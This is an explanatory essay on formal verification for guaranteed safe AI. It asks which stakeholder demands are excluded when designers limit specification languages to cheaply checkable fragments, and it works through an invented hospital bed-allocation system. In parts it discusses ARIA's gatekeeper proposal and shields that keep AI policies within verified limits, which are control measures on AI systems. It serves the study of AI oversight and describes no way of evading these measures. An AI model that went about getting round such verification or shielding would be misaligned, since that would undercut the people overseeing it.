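# Limiting stakeholders to cheaply checkable specification languages: what it saves and what it excludes

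## What does it mean to limit the language in which parties state their demands?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement, whereas testing shows only that it met the requirement in the cases tried. Engineers use it for systems in which a rare failure can kill people, such as aircraft controllers and medical device software. They write the requirement in a formal language, a notation with exact rules of meaning, so that a program can do the proving. Formal languages differ in how much they can express. As a rule, the more a language can express, the more computation it may take to check whether a system complies, so designers often work with a restricted part of a language, which logicians call a fragment.

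A system's sole owner who limits the specification language makes a private trade, accepting less ambitious guarantees to save money. When an AI system affects many people and several parties each want a guarantee about it, whoever picks the permitted fragment of the language also decides which parties can state their demands at all.

### A guarantee in three parts

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches that aim to give AI systems guarantees of this sort. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the family by three components. The world model describes mathematically how the environment responds to what the AI system does. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof that outsiders can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. If the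 world model is wrong, the guarantee may be wrong too.

Without a world model, a verifier can only relate the system's inputs to its outputs. It could confirm that a program for allocating hospital beds always names an existing ward, but not that the ward will have room the next morning. Confirming that requires a description of how patients arrive, recover and leave. People are the hard part to describe, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling them by nondeterminism. The model lists a set of things a person might do, without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for all of them.

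Verifiers differ in the strength of the guarantees they provide. On the same paper's eleven-step scale, the lower levels are kinds of testing, level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure (a proof that failure is impossible counts as a bound of zero), and level 10 also requires a proof short enough for a human to read. Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees in the paper. It also notes that finding a proof is far harder than confirming a finished one, which a few hundred lines of code can do. When people call a specification language cheap or expensive to check, they nearly always mean the work of deciding whether the system complies, which corresponds to finding the proof.

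Several parties might each bring a specification for two reasons. First, the definition says the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. Second, a proof certificate lets parties who distrust one another confirm for themselves that a system conforms to a text they can all inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, some of which states could ratify largely because each could verify what the others were doing. The comparison is limited because the parties to a treaty negotiate one common text. Parties to an AI system could do the same, or each could submit a separate demand and leave the designers to satisfy all of them, which is the arrangement where the choice of language matters.

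### An invented hospital

In this invented example, a hospital uses an AI system to assign patients to beds. The system's decision rule is called its policy. The hospital's analysts have built a world model with 1,000,000 states, each recording the occupied beds on every ward, the queue of requests by urgency, the staff on duty and any open appeals. Every hour the policy acts and the model moves to a new state. Arrivals follow known probabilities, but where a doctor may accept or override an allocation, the model lists both possibilities without assigning probabilities. Twenty parties may each submit a formal demand about the policy, including the ward nurses, the emergency department, a patients' association, the data protection officer and the health regulator.

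A trace is a step-by-step record of one complete run of the system, for example 94 beds occupied in the first hour, 95 in the second, and so on. Theorists usually treat traces as infinite, because a hospital has no planned last hour and an artificial one would distort what people can ask for.

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a standard language for demands about traces. It starts from plain statements that are true or false in a given state, such as "ward 3 is full", joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then", and adds operators that refer to time:

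- "Next": p holds one step from now. (If a bed falls free, the system offers it in the next hour.)
- "Always": p holds now and at every later step. (Occupied beds never outnumber the beds there are.)
- "Eventually": p holds now or at some later step. (This patient gets an answer.)
- "Until": q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that. (The patient stays under observation until a doctor signs the discharge.)

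Of the last three operators, "until" is the basic one. "Eventually q" means the same as "true until q", and "always p" means the same as "not eventually not p". Most of the operators' usefulness comes from nesting them. For example, "always, if a request arrives, then eventually an answer follows" means that every patient's request, whenever it comes, is eventually answered.

Demands that one can judge on each trace separately are trace properties, and two kinds matter here. A safety property is one whose every violation shows after finitely many steps. If the hospital ever puts 101 patients in 100 beds, an observer can identify the hour it happened, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A liveness property is one that no finite run can violate. If a patient has waited 10,000 hours for an answer, that does not prove that "eventually" has failed, since the answer may still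 come. Dalrymple and colleagues note that they use "safety" broadly, for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, and not in the strict sense that Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave it in 1987. A "safety specification" in their sense may therefore contain liveness properties, or things that are not trace properties at all. Below, "safety property" always has the strict sense.

Two tasks use these demands. Model checking decides whether a given system meets a given specification, for example whether an allocation policy ever overfills a ward in a given world model. Synthesis takes only the specification and the world model, and either constructs a system that complies or shows that none exists. In the ward example, it would either produce a policy that never overfills a ward or show that no such policy exists.

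The difference between checking a policy and synthesizing one matters more when there are many parties. A policy meets twenty trace properties together exactly when it meets each one separately, so a model checker can check them one at a time, and each new party adds one check. Synthesis can't be divided this way. Suppose the nurses demand that two beds on ward 3 always stay free, and the emergency department demands that no urgent patient is ever turned away. A policy can meet either demand alone, but if enough urgent patients can arrive in one night, no policy can meet both.

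### Six demands

Six of the twenty parties' demands recur from here on.

| Demand | A party that might submit it | What a checker has to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied beds never exceed capacity | Ward nurses | One run, each state by itself |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | Patients' association | One run, with no last step |
| Two patients with equal clinical data receive equal treatment | Equality body | Two runs, side by side |
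| Nobody can infer a patient's private data from the public outputs | Data protection officer | All runs that look the same from outside |
| An appeal to a human stays reachable | Patients' ombudsman | The futures still open at each moment |
| The chance of harm stays below a bound, relative to doing nothing | Health regulator | Probabilities, over an actual run and a hypothetical one |

The capacity demand is a safety property, and the demand that requests be answered is a liveness property. Equal treatment is a hyperproperty, meaning that it relates several traces to one another. Checking it involves comparing runs in which a patient's name and postcode differ but nothing clinical does, to see whether the patient gets the same bed. Privacy is also a hyperproperty. The appeal demand is a branching-time property. It requires that reaching a human reviewer always remain possible, even if nobody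 ever appeals, and a record of what happened cannot settle what else was still possible.

The sixth demand is the most elaborate, and its model comes from an actual programme document. David Dalrymple, the first programme director of Safeguarded AI at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body, wrote the programme's founding thesis. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gave this as an example of a formal specification, here with the symbols turned partly into words:

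Probability over ω [ some person v is harmed when the AI controls, and the same v is not harmed when the AI does nothing ] < 10⁻⁴

The letter ω stands for one way everything unknown might turn out, including who falls ill on which day and which nurse misses a shift. The formula compares two runs with the same ω, one with the AI in charge and one without it. Suppose the hospital's analysts draw 10,000 values of ω. In three of them, the policy harms a patient whom inaction would have spared. In fifty others, it spares a patient whom inaction would have harmed. The estimated probability of harm is then 0.0003, and the policy fails. The fifty rescues don't affect this result, because the formula measures the harm that the AI adds, not the balance of harm and benefit. A regulator may well want that, but a patients' association might not.

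It is also unclear what "doing nothing" means on a ward. If it means that nobody allocates beds, almost any policy looks harmless by comparison, so the regulator would have to specify that staff keep allocating beds as they do today. Someone also has to define "harmed". Formal notation does not settle these disputes, but it forces the parties to have them openly.

### Putting a limit on the language

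Limiting the language means announcing, before parties submit their demands, that only formulas of a certain form will be accepted. Three such limits are common.

The designers may accept only safety properties. They may set a bounded horizon, so that a demand can refer to at most a fixed number of steps, such as the next 168 hours. Or they may accept only formulas in GR(1) (generalized reactivity of rank 1), a fragment of LTL in which assumptions about the environment imply guarantees by the system. The assumptions and guarantees each consist of conditions on the start, conditions on every step, and conditions that must hold infinitely often. A GR(1) demand at the hospital might be that the urgent queue is empty infinitely often, provided that discharges free a bed infinitely often.

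Under the first limit, the nurses can submit their capacity demand as it stands, but the patients' association cannot submit "eventually answered". Under each of the three limits, the demands of the equality body, the data protection officer, the ombudsman and the regulator are not well-formed submissions as the table words them.

The policy may still meet an excluded demand, such as treating equal patients equally, but the hospital will have no proof either way. If the designers obtain the policy by synthesis, excluding a demand can also affect which policy they get, because the synthesis program searches for any policy that meets the accepted demands and ignores the rest. It may return one that breaks an excluded demand even when another policy would have met the accepted demands without breaking it.

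### Who is choosing, and what they choose

The choice between rich and poor languages matters in practice because people who work on guarantees for AI have not settled it. Some documents from the last few years favour rich languages and others favour poor ones, sometimes within the same programme.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications on a scale of eight levels, by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. At level 0 there is no specification. At level 1 human judges go by their intuitions, and at level 2 a black-box AI system interprets a text in ordinary language. Level 3, the first formal level, consists of hand-written specifications for limited properties that are relatively easy to express. Level 4 uses logic for the overall specification but trained neural networks for concepts that are hard to define, so a network might decide what counts as "urgent". At level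 5 AI systems assemble specifications from parts that humans have audited. Level 6 consists of hand-written specifications for comprehensive properties that take substantial effort to formalise. Level 7 is a specification that "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts".

A language limit puts parties at roughly level 3. The match is loose because the scale measures how hard a property is to write, while a language limit is meant to restrict how hard it is to check. A property that is easy to write may be hard to check, and vice versa. The ombudsman's demand takes one short line in a suitable logic, whereas "no patient comes to harm" might take years to define and then turn out to be an ordinary safety property. The scale also doesn't measure whose wants a specification covers, so a hand-written level 3 specification could serve all twenty parties a little or one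 of them thoroughly.

The same paper allows specifications to use probabilistic temporal logic (temporal logic with probabilities attached), counterfactual queries and hyperproperties, so in principle they could express the demands of the equality body and the regulator. One of its worked examples, an autonomous vehicle, uses a "rulebook", an ordered set of rules each written in whatever formalism suits it. The paper does exclude one kind of demand, an evaluation without an upper limit. A party could not ask a system to "treat as many patients as possible", but could ask it to "treat at least 95 per cent of urgent patients within four hours". This restriction is meant to ensure that a system can satisfy its specification completely, so that the pressure to optimise ends, rather than to save computation.

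In discussing deployment, they do point out that a shorter horizon makes verification less complex. A system could run for a fixed period and then stop or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier clears it again. Short horizons also limit the effect of errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy with a proof for n steps will comply in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose ε for the hospital is one in 10,000 per hour. A proof that covers a week then guarantees compliance with a probability of at least 98 per cent, but a proof that covers a year guarantees only about 42 per cent. So a party that loses its long-range demand may be losing only a weak guarantee, at least where the model is the main source of doubt. The formula is cautious, because it assumes that any error in the model could ruin the result.

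Dalrymple raised the problem of whose demands count in the same thesis that proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI workflow that would let another AI system act only within verified limits. He warned that a method for building systems that obey arbitrary specifications carries a substantial risk that the specifications "may not be adequately informed by all affected stakeholders". His remedy was to fund deliberation and bargaining alongside the mathematics.

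In October 2024 this became a funding call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), which offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams from the social, economic, legal and political sciences. Among other things, it sought bargaining methods for stakeholders with irreconcilable goals and risk tolerances. One example was a method for combining reach-avoid specifications into a single function that scores whole trajectories. A reach-avoid specification names a set of states to reach and a set to avoid on the way. For the hospital, the patients' association might name "request answered" as the state to reach, and the nurses "ward over capacity" as the state to avoid. The function would then score each trajectory by how well it meets the parties' combined demands.

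A function that scores one trajectory at a time is attractive when parties disagree, because it gives all their demands the same form and lets a mathematician trade one off against another. But it cannot express the equality body's complaint, which shows only when two trajectories are compared. The call did not present this as a rule about who may ask for what, and it gave reach-avoid specifications only as an example, alongside broader work on deliberation. Such limits probably usually arise this way, though, when somebody needs a convenient common format for aggregating demands. The call's appendix introduces another limit in passing when it describes the planned training of policies as aiming at finite-horizon safety guarantees.

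The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that frontier models had improved faster than he had expected. He now saw much less value in a team dedicated to building specialised AI for the workflow, and preferred to widen the mathematical toolkit that general AI systems would use. His successor as programme director, Ammann, set out the new aims in the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). She reports that the £18 million once meant for machine learning has moved to tooling. She also considers timely international consensus on a gatekeeper less likely than before, and the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, with cybersecurity as its first application.

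She still wants a broad specification language, with probabilistic temporal-logic claims and counterfactual queries. Her example is again an upper bound on harm relative to doing nothing. She rejects a fixed limit on the language for describing systems, because hard-coding any one modelling language "would prematurely cap the scope of potential applications". Her list of possible domains includes healthcare delivery and triage, so the invented hospital is close to the uses she envisages for the programme. She also leaves open how specifications can be legitimate in the eyes of the people they affect.

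The funding currently on offer is for narrower work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invites proposals, in a round that opened on 4 September 2026, for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its key security properties under stated threat models. The parties to a firewall mostly want similar things from it. Someone will have to decide how much each party may say in cases like a hospital, where the parties' demands are less alike.

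If AI systems search for proofs ever more efficiently, as Ammann hopes, designers will have less reason to limit the language in which parties state their demands, but they will still have some. In rich languages, the worst-case work grows so steeply with the size of the problem that faster machines can handle only slightly larger problems, and a model with a million states is small for a real hospital.

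When designers limit the language, the saving goes to whoever pays for the computing, while the loss falls on particular parties. The size of the saving depends on the language fragment, the world model, and whether the task is model checking or synthesis. Under a safety-only rule, the nurses give up nothing and the ombudsman gives up the whole demand. Whether that is fair depends first on whether the excluded demands would have taken more computation to check. If the ombudsman's demand took no more than the nurses', the hospital would have excluded a party without saving anything.

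## How much cost does a smaller language save?

The saving depends on the task. A smaller language saves little if a hospital only wants to check an existing policy and the parties' demands are short, but it can save a great deal if the hospital wants a program to construct the policy. If the policy is a neural network, the most demanding part of the work may have nothing to do with the language.

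### Checking a finished policy

Suppose the hospital has its policy. For now, we ignore probabilities and treat every arrival the world model allows as possible. The policy and the world model together form a graph with 1,000,000 states and an arrow from each state to every state that can follow it within the hour. Every trace is a path through this graph.

A model checker usually checks an LTL demand in three steps. It first negates the demand and builds an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that violate the demand. An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that moves between them as it reads a trace. The checker then runs the graph and the automaton side by side. Each state of the combined system, called the product, pairs a hospital state with an automaton state. Finally, the checker searches the product for a path into a loop that passes through an accepting state, which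 the automaton must keep revisiting for the trace to count as a violation. Because the product is finite, any policy that can break the demand can break it by repeating such a loop, and the hospital can see from the loop how the violation happens.

The patients' association demands that every request eventually get an answer. A trace violates this if a patient makes a request and no answer ever follows. An automaton needs only two states to detect a violation. At any request it may switch from the first state to the second, and it can stay in the second only while no answer comes. The product then has 2,000,000 states. The checker might find a loop in which more urgent patients arrive every night and one request stays at the back of the queue.

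In general, the automaton has a state for each combination of the formula's parts that can be true together, so a formula with n parts gives at most about 2ⁿ states. The search takes time proportional to the size of the product, so the whole check takes time roughly proportional to the size of the model times 2ⁿ. Orna Lichtenstein and Amir Pnueli published an algorithm of this kind in 1985, and *A traditional tree-style tableau for LTL* (2016) describes it as exponential in the formula and linear in the model. The association's demand has five parts ("request", "answer", "eventually answer", the "if ... then" and the "always"), so the bound allows 32 automaton states, though two are enough.

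### What dropping operators achieves

Limiting parties to some of LTL's temporal operators may not remove the factor 2ⁿ. In 1985, A. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke worked out how hard model checking is under such limits. With all the operators, the problem is PSPACE-complete. It can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, but it is as hard as any problem that can be solved this way, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. If parties may use only "eventually" (and with it "always"), the problem becomes NP-complete. Solutions are then easy to confirm, but as far as anyone knows, finding them can still take exponential time. Adding "next" or allowing "until" makes the problem PSPACE-complete again.

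In *The Tractability of Model-Checking for LTL*, Bauland, Mundhenk and colleagues (2008) also restricted "and", "or" and "not". They found that if a language keeps all three, model checking is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems) for every choice of forward-looking temporal operators. Even "until" without "and", "or" or "not" is NP-hard. The only temporal operator that stays easy alongside all three is "since", which looks backwards. There is nothing to look back on at the first step of a trace, so a demand whose only temporal operator is "since" constrains only the first hour.

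Some combinations in their table are easy but weak. The table covers whether some run satisfies a formula, while the hospital wants to know whether all runs do. *On the size of data structures used in symbolic model checking* (2010) calls these existential and universal model checking. All runs satisfy a demand exactly when no run satisfies its negation, so the table applies to the hospital's question if we swap "always" with "eventually" and "and" with "or". After this swap, the largest easy language with both "always" and "eventually" has "and" as its only other connective. A party could use it to demand that ward 3 never be overfull and that the urgent queue be empty infinitely often. But it could not demand that every request eventually get an answer, because "if a request arrives, an answer eventually follows" means "either no request arrives, or an answer eventually follows", which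 requires "or".

Accepting only safety properties doesn't lower the worst case either. Bauland and colleagues' table lists formulas that combine "until" with "and" and "or" as PSPACE-hard, and the negation of such a formula is a safety property. Limiting the vocabulary also leaves the worst case unchanged. *On complexity of propositional Linear-time Temporal Logic with finitely many variables* (2017) proves that model checking stays PSPACE-complete even if formulas may mention only one plain statement, such as "ward 3 is full".

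### Short demands on a large model

These results are less discouraging than they sound because they concern what happens as formulas grow long. *LTL Fragments are Hard for Standard Parameterisations* (Lück and Meier, 2015) repeats a construction by Sistla and Clarke that illustrates this. Suppose a logic puzzle has 100 yes-or-no unknowns and 400 conditions, each of which requires at least one of three named unknowns to have a certain value. In the corresponding model, every run passes the unknowns one by one and goes through either "yes" or "no" at each. The model needs only about 200 states, but it has 2¹⁰⁰ runs, one for each way of filling in the puzzle. The formula to check requires that at least one of the 400 conditions fails. All runs satisfy it exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a checker that was always fast would also solve every such puzzle fast.

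That demand contains 1,200 occurrences of "eventually", three for each condition, while the association's demand contains one. The hardness results apply to a language that allows both demands, but the hospital can learn little from them about the demands its parties are likely to send in. If formulas stay below a fixed length, the factor 2ⁿ is bounded by a constant, and checking time grows only in proportion to the size of the model. Lück and Meier report that Lichtenstein and Pnueli recognized this in 1985 and did not regard the exponential factor as an obstacle, because in practice the size of the model dominates the checking time.

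*Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) describes state explosion, in which the number of states in a model grows exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a hospital give 2²⁰ combinations, slightly more than a million, and each further fact can double the number.

Suppose all twenty parties at the hospital have submitted trace properties, and each demand needs a monitor, a small automaton that runs beside the system, with eight states. Each check then covers a product of 8,000,000 states. The checker can take trace properties one at a time, so the twenty checks cover 1.6 × 10⁸ states in total. If each state has ten successors and the checker follows a million arrows per second, the checks take about 27 minutes, and the checker only has to hold one product in memory at a time. Running all the monitors at once could require checking 8²⁰, or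 about 10¹⁸, combinations of monitor states for every state of the hospital.

Suppose a stricter language limit reduced every monitor from eight states to two. The work would fall to 4 × 10⁷ product states, saving about twenty minutes. Adding one yes-or-no fact to the world model could add 27 minutes to the original running time. When checking a finished policy without probabilities, designers who want to save computation should therefore look for savings in the world model before limiting the parties' languages.

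### When arrivals are random

The world model gives probabilities for arrivals, and these change the result of the check as well as its cost. The association's demand fails in a loop where more urgent patients arrive every night for ever. If each night has some chance, however small, of bringing no urgent patients, the probability that the loop continues for ever is zero. The policy fails the plain check, but it may still answer every request with probability one, which is probably all the association wanted.

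If all the remaining uncertainty is random, the policy and the world model together form a Markov chain, a graph in which each arrow has a probability. Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 1995 that deciding whether an LTL demand holds on a Markov chain with probability one takes time linear in the size of the chain and exponential in the length of the formula, which is about the same as for the plain check.

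The invented hospital's model is a Markov decision process rather than a Markov chain, because some steps are random but others are the doctors' choices, to which the model assigns no probabilities. The checker has to show that the demand holds however the doctors choose, even if their choices depend on everything that has happened so far. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis found an algorithm for this case whose running time is polynomial in the size of the model but doubly exponential in the length of the formula, with a factor of the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ. They also proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

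The extra exponential arises because the plain check can use an automaton that guesses the future. The automaton for the association's demand switches state at a request that will never be answered, although the trace so far doesn't show this. Guessing works when the checker can choose the future, but when the future is random, guessing correctly would require knowing the outcome in advance. The standard method therefore uses a deterministic automaton, whose next state depends only on what has already happened. This automaton can be exponentially larger.

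Suppose the nurses want a rota rule that a ward taking an emergency case must not take another exactly 24 hours later. An automaton that can guess when to start counting needs 26 states to catch a violation, one for waiting, 24 for counting the hours and one for having found it. A deterministic monitor must remember whether an emergency came in during each of the last 24 hours, which gives 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) combinations. The rule would pass both a safety-only limit and a 168-hour horizon, since it is a safety property and looks only 24 hours ahead. Neither limit reduces the number of states the rule needs, yet both exclude the association's demand, which needs two.

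The nurses need the large monitor only if they ask for a numerical bound, for example that the chance of breaking the rule within a year stay below one per cent. If they ask for probability one, the checker can ignore the probabilities. Any violation of a safety property occurs within finitely many steps, and every finite sequence of possible events has positive probability, so the rule holds with probability one exactly when no run breaks it. Here the safety-only limit reduces the computation, because the plain check replaces a doubly exponential one.

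Probabilities also complicate the separate checks. If each of the twenty demands holds with probability one, then all twenty hold together with probability one. If each has up to a 0.5 per cent chance of failing, separate checks establish only that the chance of at least one failure is at most 10 per cent. The checker would have to run all the monitors together to find the exact figure.

### Constructing a policy

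A smaller language saves the most computation in synthesis, where the program has to find a policy that meets the demand whatever the environment does. This makes the task a game between the policy and the environment. The policy has to act on what has happened so far, so the program again needs a deterministic automaton. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that synthesis from LTL is complete for doubly exponential time. This result is firmer than the ones about NP and PSPACE because it proves that the worst case is slow, while nobody has proved that NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problems can't be solved quickly. If n is the number of parts in the formula, a bound of 2 to the power 2ⁿ automaton states is about 4.3 billion when n is five.

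For a safety property with a small deterministic monitor, the program takes the product of the model and the monitor and deletes every state in which the demand has already failed. It then repeatedly deletes states from which the environment can force a move into a deleted state, whatever the policy does, until no such states are left. In the ward example, it would first delete the states with 101 patients in 100 beds, then perhaps those with 100 patients, no discharge due and no way to divert an ambulance. If the starting state remains, a policy that always stays among the remaining states meets the demand; otherwise, no policy can. With careful bookkeeping, the computation grows only in proportion to the size of the product. GR(1) takes more computation, but the amount is still polynomial in the number of states.

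The table gives the worst-case complexity for one demand, where n is the length of the formula and m is the number of states of a deterministic monitor. The figures for LTL come from Sistla and Clarke, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, and Pnueli and Rosner. The others follow from standard searches on finite graphs.

| Task | Any LTL demand | Safety properties only | GR(1) only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a policy, no probabilities | Model size × 2ⁿ; PSPACE-complete | Same worst case; model size × m with a monitor | Polynomial |
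| Check on a Markov chain, with probability one | Model size × 2ⁿ; PSPACE-complete | Same as without probabilities | Polynomial |
| Check on a Markov decision process, with probability one | Polynomial in the model, doubly exponential in n | Same as without probabilities | Polynomial |
| Synthesise a policy against any environment | Polynomial in the model for a fixed formula, doubly exponential in n | Model size × m with a monitor | Polynomial in the number of states |

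The synthesis entries understate the problem for twenty parties, because the program has to track all the monitors at once. Even so, the table shows why people who build systems by synthesis care so much about fragments. It also shows why their reasons don't necessarily apply to a hospital that trains its policy some other way and only wants to check the result.

### When the policy is a neural network

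The checks above work on a policy written as a list with one action for each state of the model. If the policy is a neural network and the model is finite, the hospital can produce this list by running the network once for each of the 1,000,000 states, and then apply the same checks. But when the network's input is a patient's record, with blood pressure, age and laboratory values that can vary almost continuously, no list covers every possible record, so the verifier has to reason about whole regions of inputs.

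Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, is NP-complete. ReLUs, which were already very common, pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Once the case for each unit is fixed, the network reduces to a set of linear equations that the standard simplex method can handle, but n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases.

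The properties in question are very simple. A party at the hospital might ask that the network not rank "wait" first for any record with an urgency score above 0.9. This demand refers to a single decision and contains no "always", "eventually" or "until", so all three language limits would admit it. Checking it can still take time exponential in the size of the network, though not in the length of the demand.

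Checking a network often takes less work than the worst case. Katz and colleagues tried their method on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, and going through all 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units would be infeasible. Their program postponed the choice for each unit as long as it could, and many units never needed one. It proved, for example, that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

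Neural network verifiers have improved a lot since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 queries about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of about two minutes per query. When researchers first posed these queries, some took days and some never finished. The best tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems on the main track, including all 18 about an image classifier with 138 million parameters. A team at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, which solved 3,108, in two months with an AI coding assistant, so verifiers may be getting easier to build too.

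A hospital needs a guarantee for every situation its policy can meet, including those created by the policy's own earlier decisions. The queries about the classifier with 138 million parameters are much narrower. Each concerns small changes to the pixels of one image, and a guarantee about one image doesn't cover the next, so these results don't show that a hospital could now verify a network of that size. The competition has some problems closer to the hospital's, but their networks are tiny. In one set, the verifier has to show that a controlled system respects its constraints and never leaves its safe region, for every state in a bounded space. The networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and between two and six input variables, and three tools solved all 12 problems. Another set concerns the stability of a controller for a simple model of a drone and uses a network with 275 parameters.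 Two tools solved all 80 problems, and no other tool solved more than nine.

Difficulty also doesn't depend on size alone. One set of 60 problems used much smaller image classifiers that their developers had trained to be easy to certify, but the organisers deliberately included cases that a leading verifier had failed to solve. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60.

Parties who don't trust one another have a further reason for caution, because the competition does not yet require a tool to supply a proof when it reports that a property holds. Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal. They also counted 94 answers from the fourth-place tool as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with one from the winner. Without a proof, the patients' association would have to trust the verifier's result.

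Until 2026, the competition's standard specification format could not express properties that involve running the same network more than once, such as a comparison of its answers to two inputs. The new version can, and every problem set on the main track came with a version in the new format. Researchers expanded the language while the computation needed for verification was still the main obstacle.

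### What a limit on syntax controls

The kind of model matters as much as the kind of policy. *Verifying linear temporal specifications of constant-rate multi-mode systems* (Blondin, Offtermatt and Sansfaçon-Buchanan, 2023) studies systems with real-valued quantities that rise or fall at a constant rate in each operating mode. A hospital's oxygen supply might be one, with the level in the tank falling faster when more wards are open. The paper classifies all 56 languages that can be built from "until", "eventually", "always", "and", "or" and "not" with at least one temporal operator. Checking takes polynomial time for some, is NP-complete for others, and is undecidable for the rest, which means that no program can give the right answer in every case. The language with only "always" and "or" is undecidable here, although Bauland and colleagues place the same combination among the easiest to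 check when the model is finite. If the hospital switched from a finite model to one of this kind, a language limit chosen to keep checking fast could stop working.

So a limit on syntax controls only one factor in the amount of computation, the size of the automaton that a demand requires, and controls it imperfectly, as the nurses' rota rule shows. It does not affect the number of states in the world model or the size of a neural policy. In synthesis, the automaton can easily be the most important factor, and a limit may determine whether the program finishes at all. For a finished policy on a finite model, the safety-only limit excludes the association's demand that every request eventually get an answer. The hospital could have checked that demand in about twenty seconds, on the same speed assumptions as before and ignoring probabilities.

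## What can a party demand with safety properties alone?

If stakeholders can specify only safety properties, the patients' association cannot demand that every request eventually get an answer. It can still demand an answer within 30 hours, which is a safety property, although checking this may take the hospital more computation than checking the open-ended demand.

### Checking the capacity demand

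A bad prefix is the beginning of a run after which no continuation can satisfy the demand. For example, if the demand is never to have more patients than beds, a few hours that end with 101 patients and 100 beds are a bad prefix. A trace property is a safety property if every run that violates it begins with a bad prefix.

To find a violation of a safety property, the checker therefore only has to find a finite path to a bad state. This is a reachability search, and it is simpler than the search for a path into a loop that the association's open-ended demand requires. For the nurses' demand, it has four steps:

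1. The checker builds a monitor with two states, "fine" and "violated". The monitor starts in "fine", moves to "violated" when there are more patients than beds, and stays there.
2. It pairs each hospital state with a monitor state. Nothing that happens after a violation matters, so the search never continues past a "violated" pair and expands at most 1,000,000 pairs.
3. From the starting state, it lists every state the hospital can reach in one hour, then in two hours, and so on. It skips states it has already listed and notes which state each new one came from.
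4. If it reaches a "violated" pair, it follows its notes back to the start and reports the path as a counterexample. If it runs out of new states first, no run breaks the demand.

Suppose the policy treats a bed as free as soon as a doctor signs the discharge. The checker might report a run in which all 100 beds are full, a doctor signs one discharge, and the policy gives that bed to an emergency patient while the first patient is still waiting for transport. The checker searches hour by hour, so no shorter run breaks the demand. The analysts can then see whether the error is in the policy or in the world model, which perhaps leaves out a discharge lounge.

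At the speed assumed earlier, the full search takes about ten seconds. If it finds no violation, the set of states it visited is a proof. The nurses can confirm with a short program of their own that the set contains the starting state, that no arrow leads out of it, and that no state in it has too many patients.

### Enforcing a demand while the system runs

Because every violation of a safety property happens at a definite step, a hospital can also prevent violations as the system runs. A shield is a program that sits between the policy and the hospital and replaces any action that would lead to a violation. It has to act early, because overfilling a ward can become unavoidable before the ward is overfull, so it keeps the system within the states that remain after the deletion procedure used for synthesis.

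Building a shield takes the same amount of computation whether the policy is a short list or a huge neural network, because the computation uses only the world model and the monitor. A hospital could therefore shield a network that it cannot verify, although the guarantee would still depend on the world model being right. The computation is harder when the inputs are numbers from an infinite range. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) describes the underlying game, in which one position may have infinitely many successors.

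A shield cannot enforce "eventually" in this way, because no finite wait violates it, so the shield never has to intervene at any step. Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a mechanism can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a run and stop it.

### What the liveness half contains

Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in the 1980s that every trace property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. For any demand P, the safety half is "the run has no bad prefix for P", and the liveness half is "either P holds, or the run has a bad prefix for P". A run satisfies P exactly when it satisfies both halves. Every finite run can be extended to satisfy the liveness half. If it already contains a bad prefix, every continuation satisfies the liveness half, and if it doesn't, some continuation satisfies P.

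A party limited to safety properties can still express part of some demands that include a liveness property. For example, "the patient stays under observation until a doctor signs the discharge" combines a safety property, "observation does not end before a doctor signs", with a liveness property, "a doctor eventually signs". The party can demand only the first, so the patient could remain under observation forever if no doctor signs.

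With safety properties alone, the association can't express any part of its demand. Any finite run can continue with an answer to every open request, so the demand has no bad prefixes, and its safety half allows every run. A weaker safety property doesn't help, because any safety property that rules out a run has a bad prefix, and that prefix has a continuation in which every patient gets an answer. The property would therefore exclude some runs that the association would have accepted.

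If the parties submit only prohibitions, such as never overfilling a ward or never discharging a patient without a signature, a synthesis program may return a policy that admits nobody and answers nobody. That policy violates neither prohibition.

### Replacing "eventually" with a deadline

Safety properties can also require action if they include a time limit. With one-hour steps, "Every request gets an answer within 30 steps" means that the answer comes in the same hour as the request or in one of the next 30 hours. A run that leaves a request open longer than that has a bad prefix, so the demand is a safety property.

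Its monitor counts how many hours the oldest open request has been waiting. The count is 0 when no request is open, and the demand fails if the count would exceed 30. The monitor therefore needs 31 values, 0 to 30, which fit in five Boolean variables because 2⁵ is 32. The spare combination can mark a violation.

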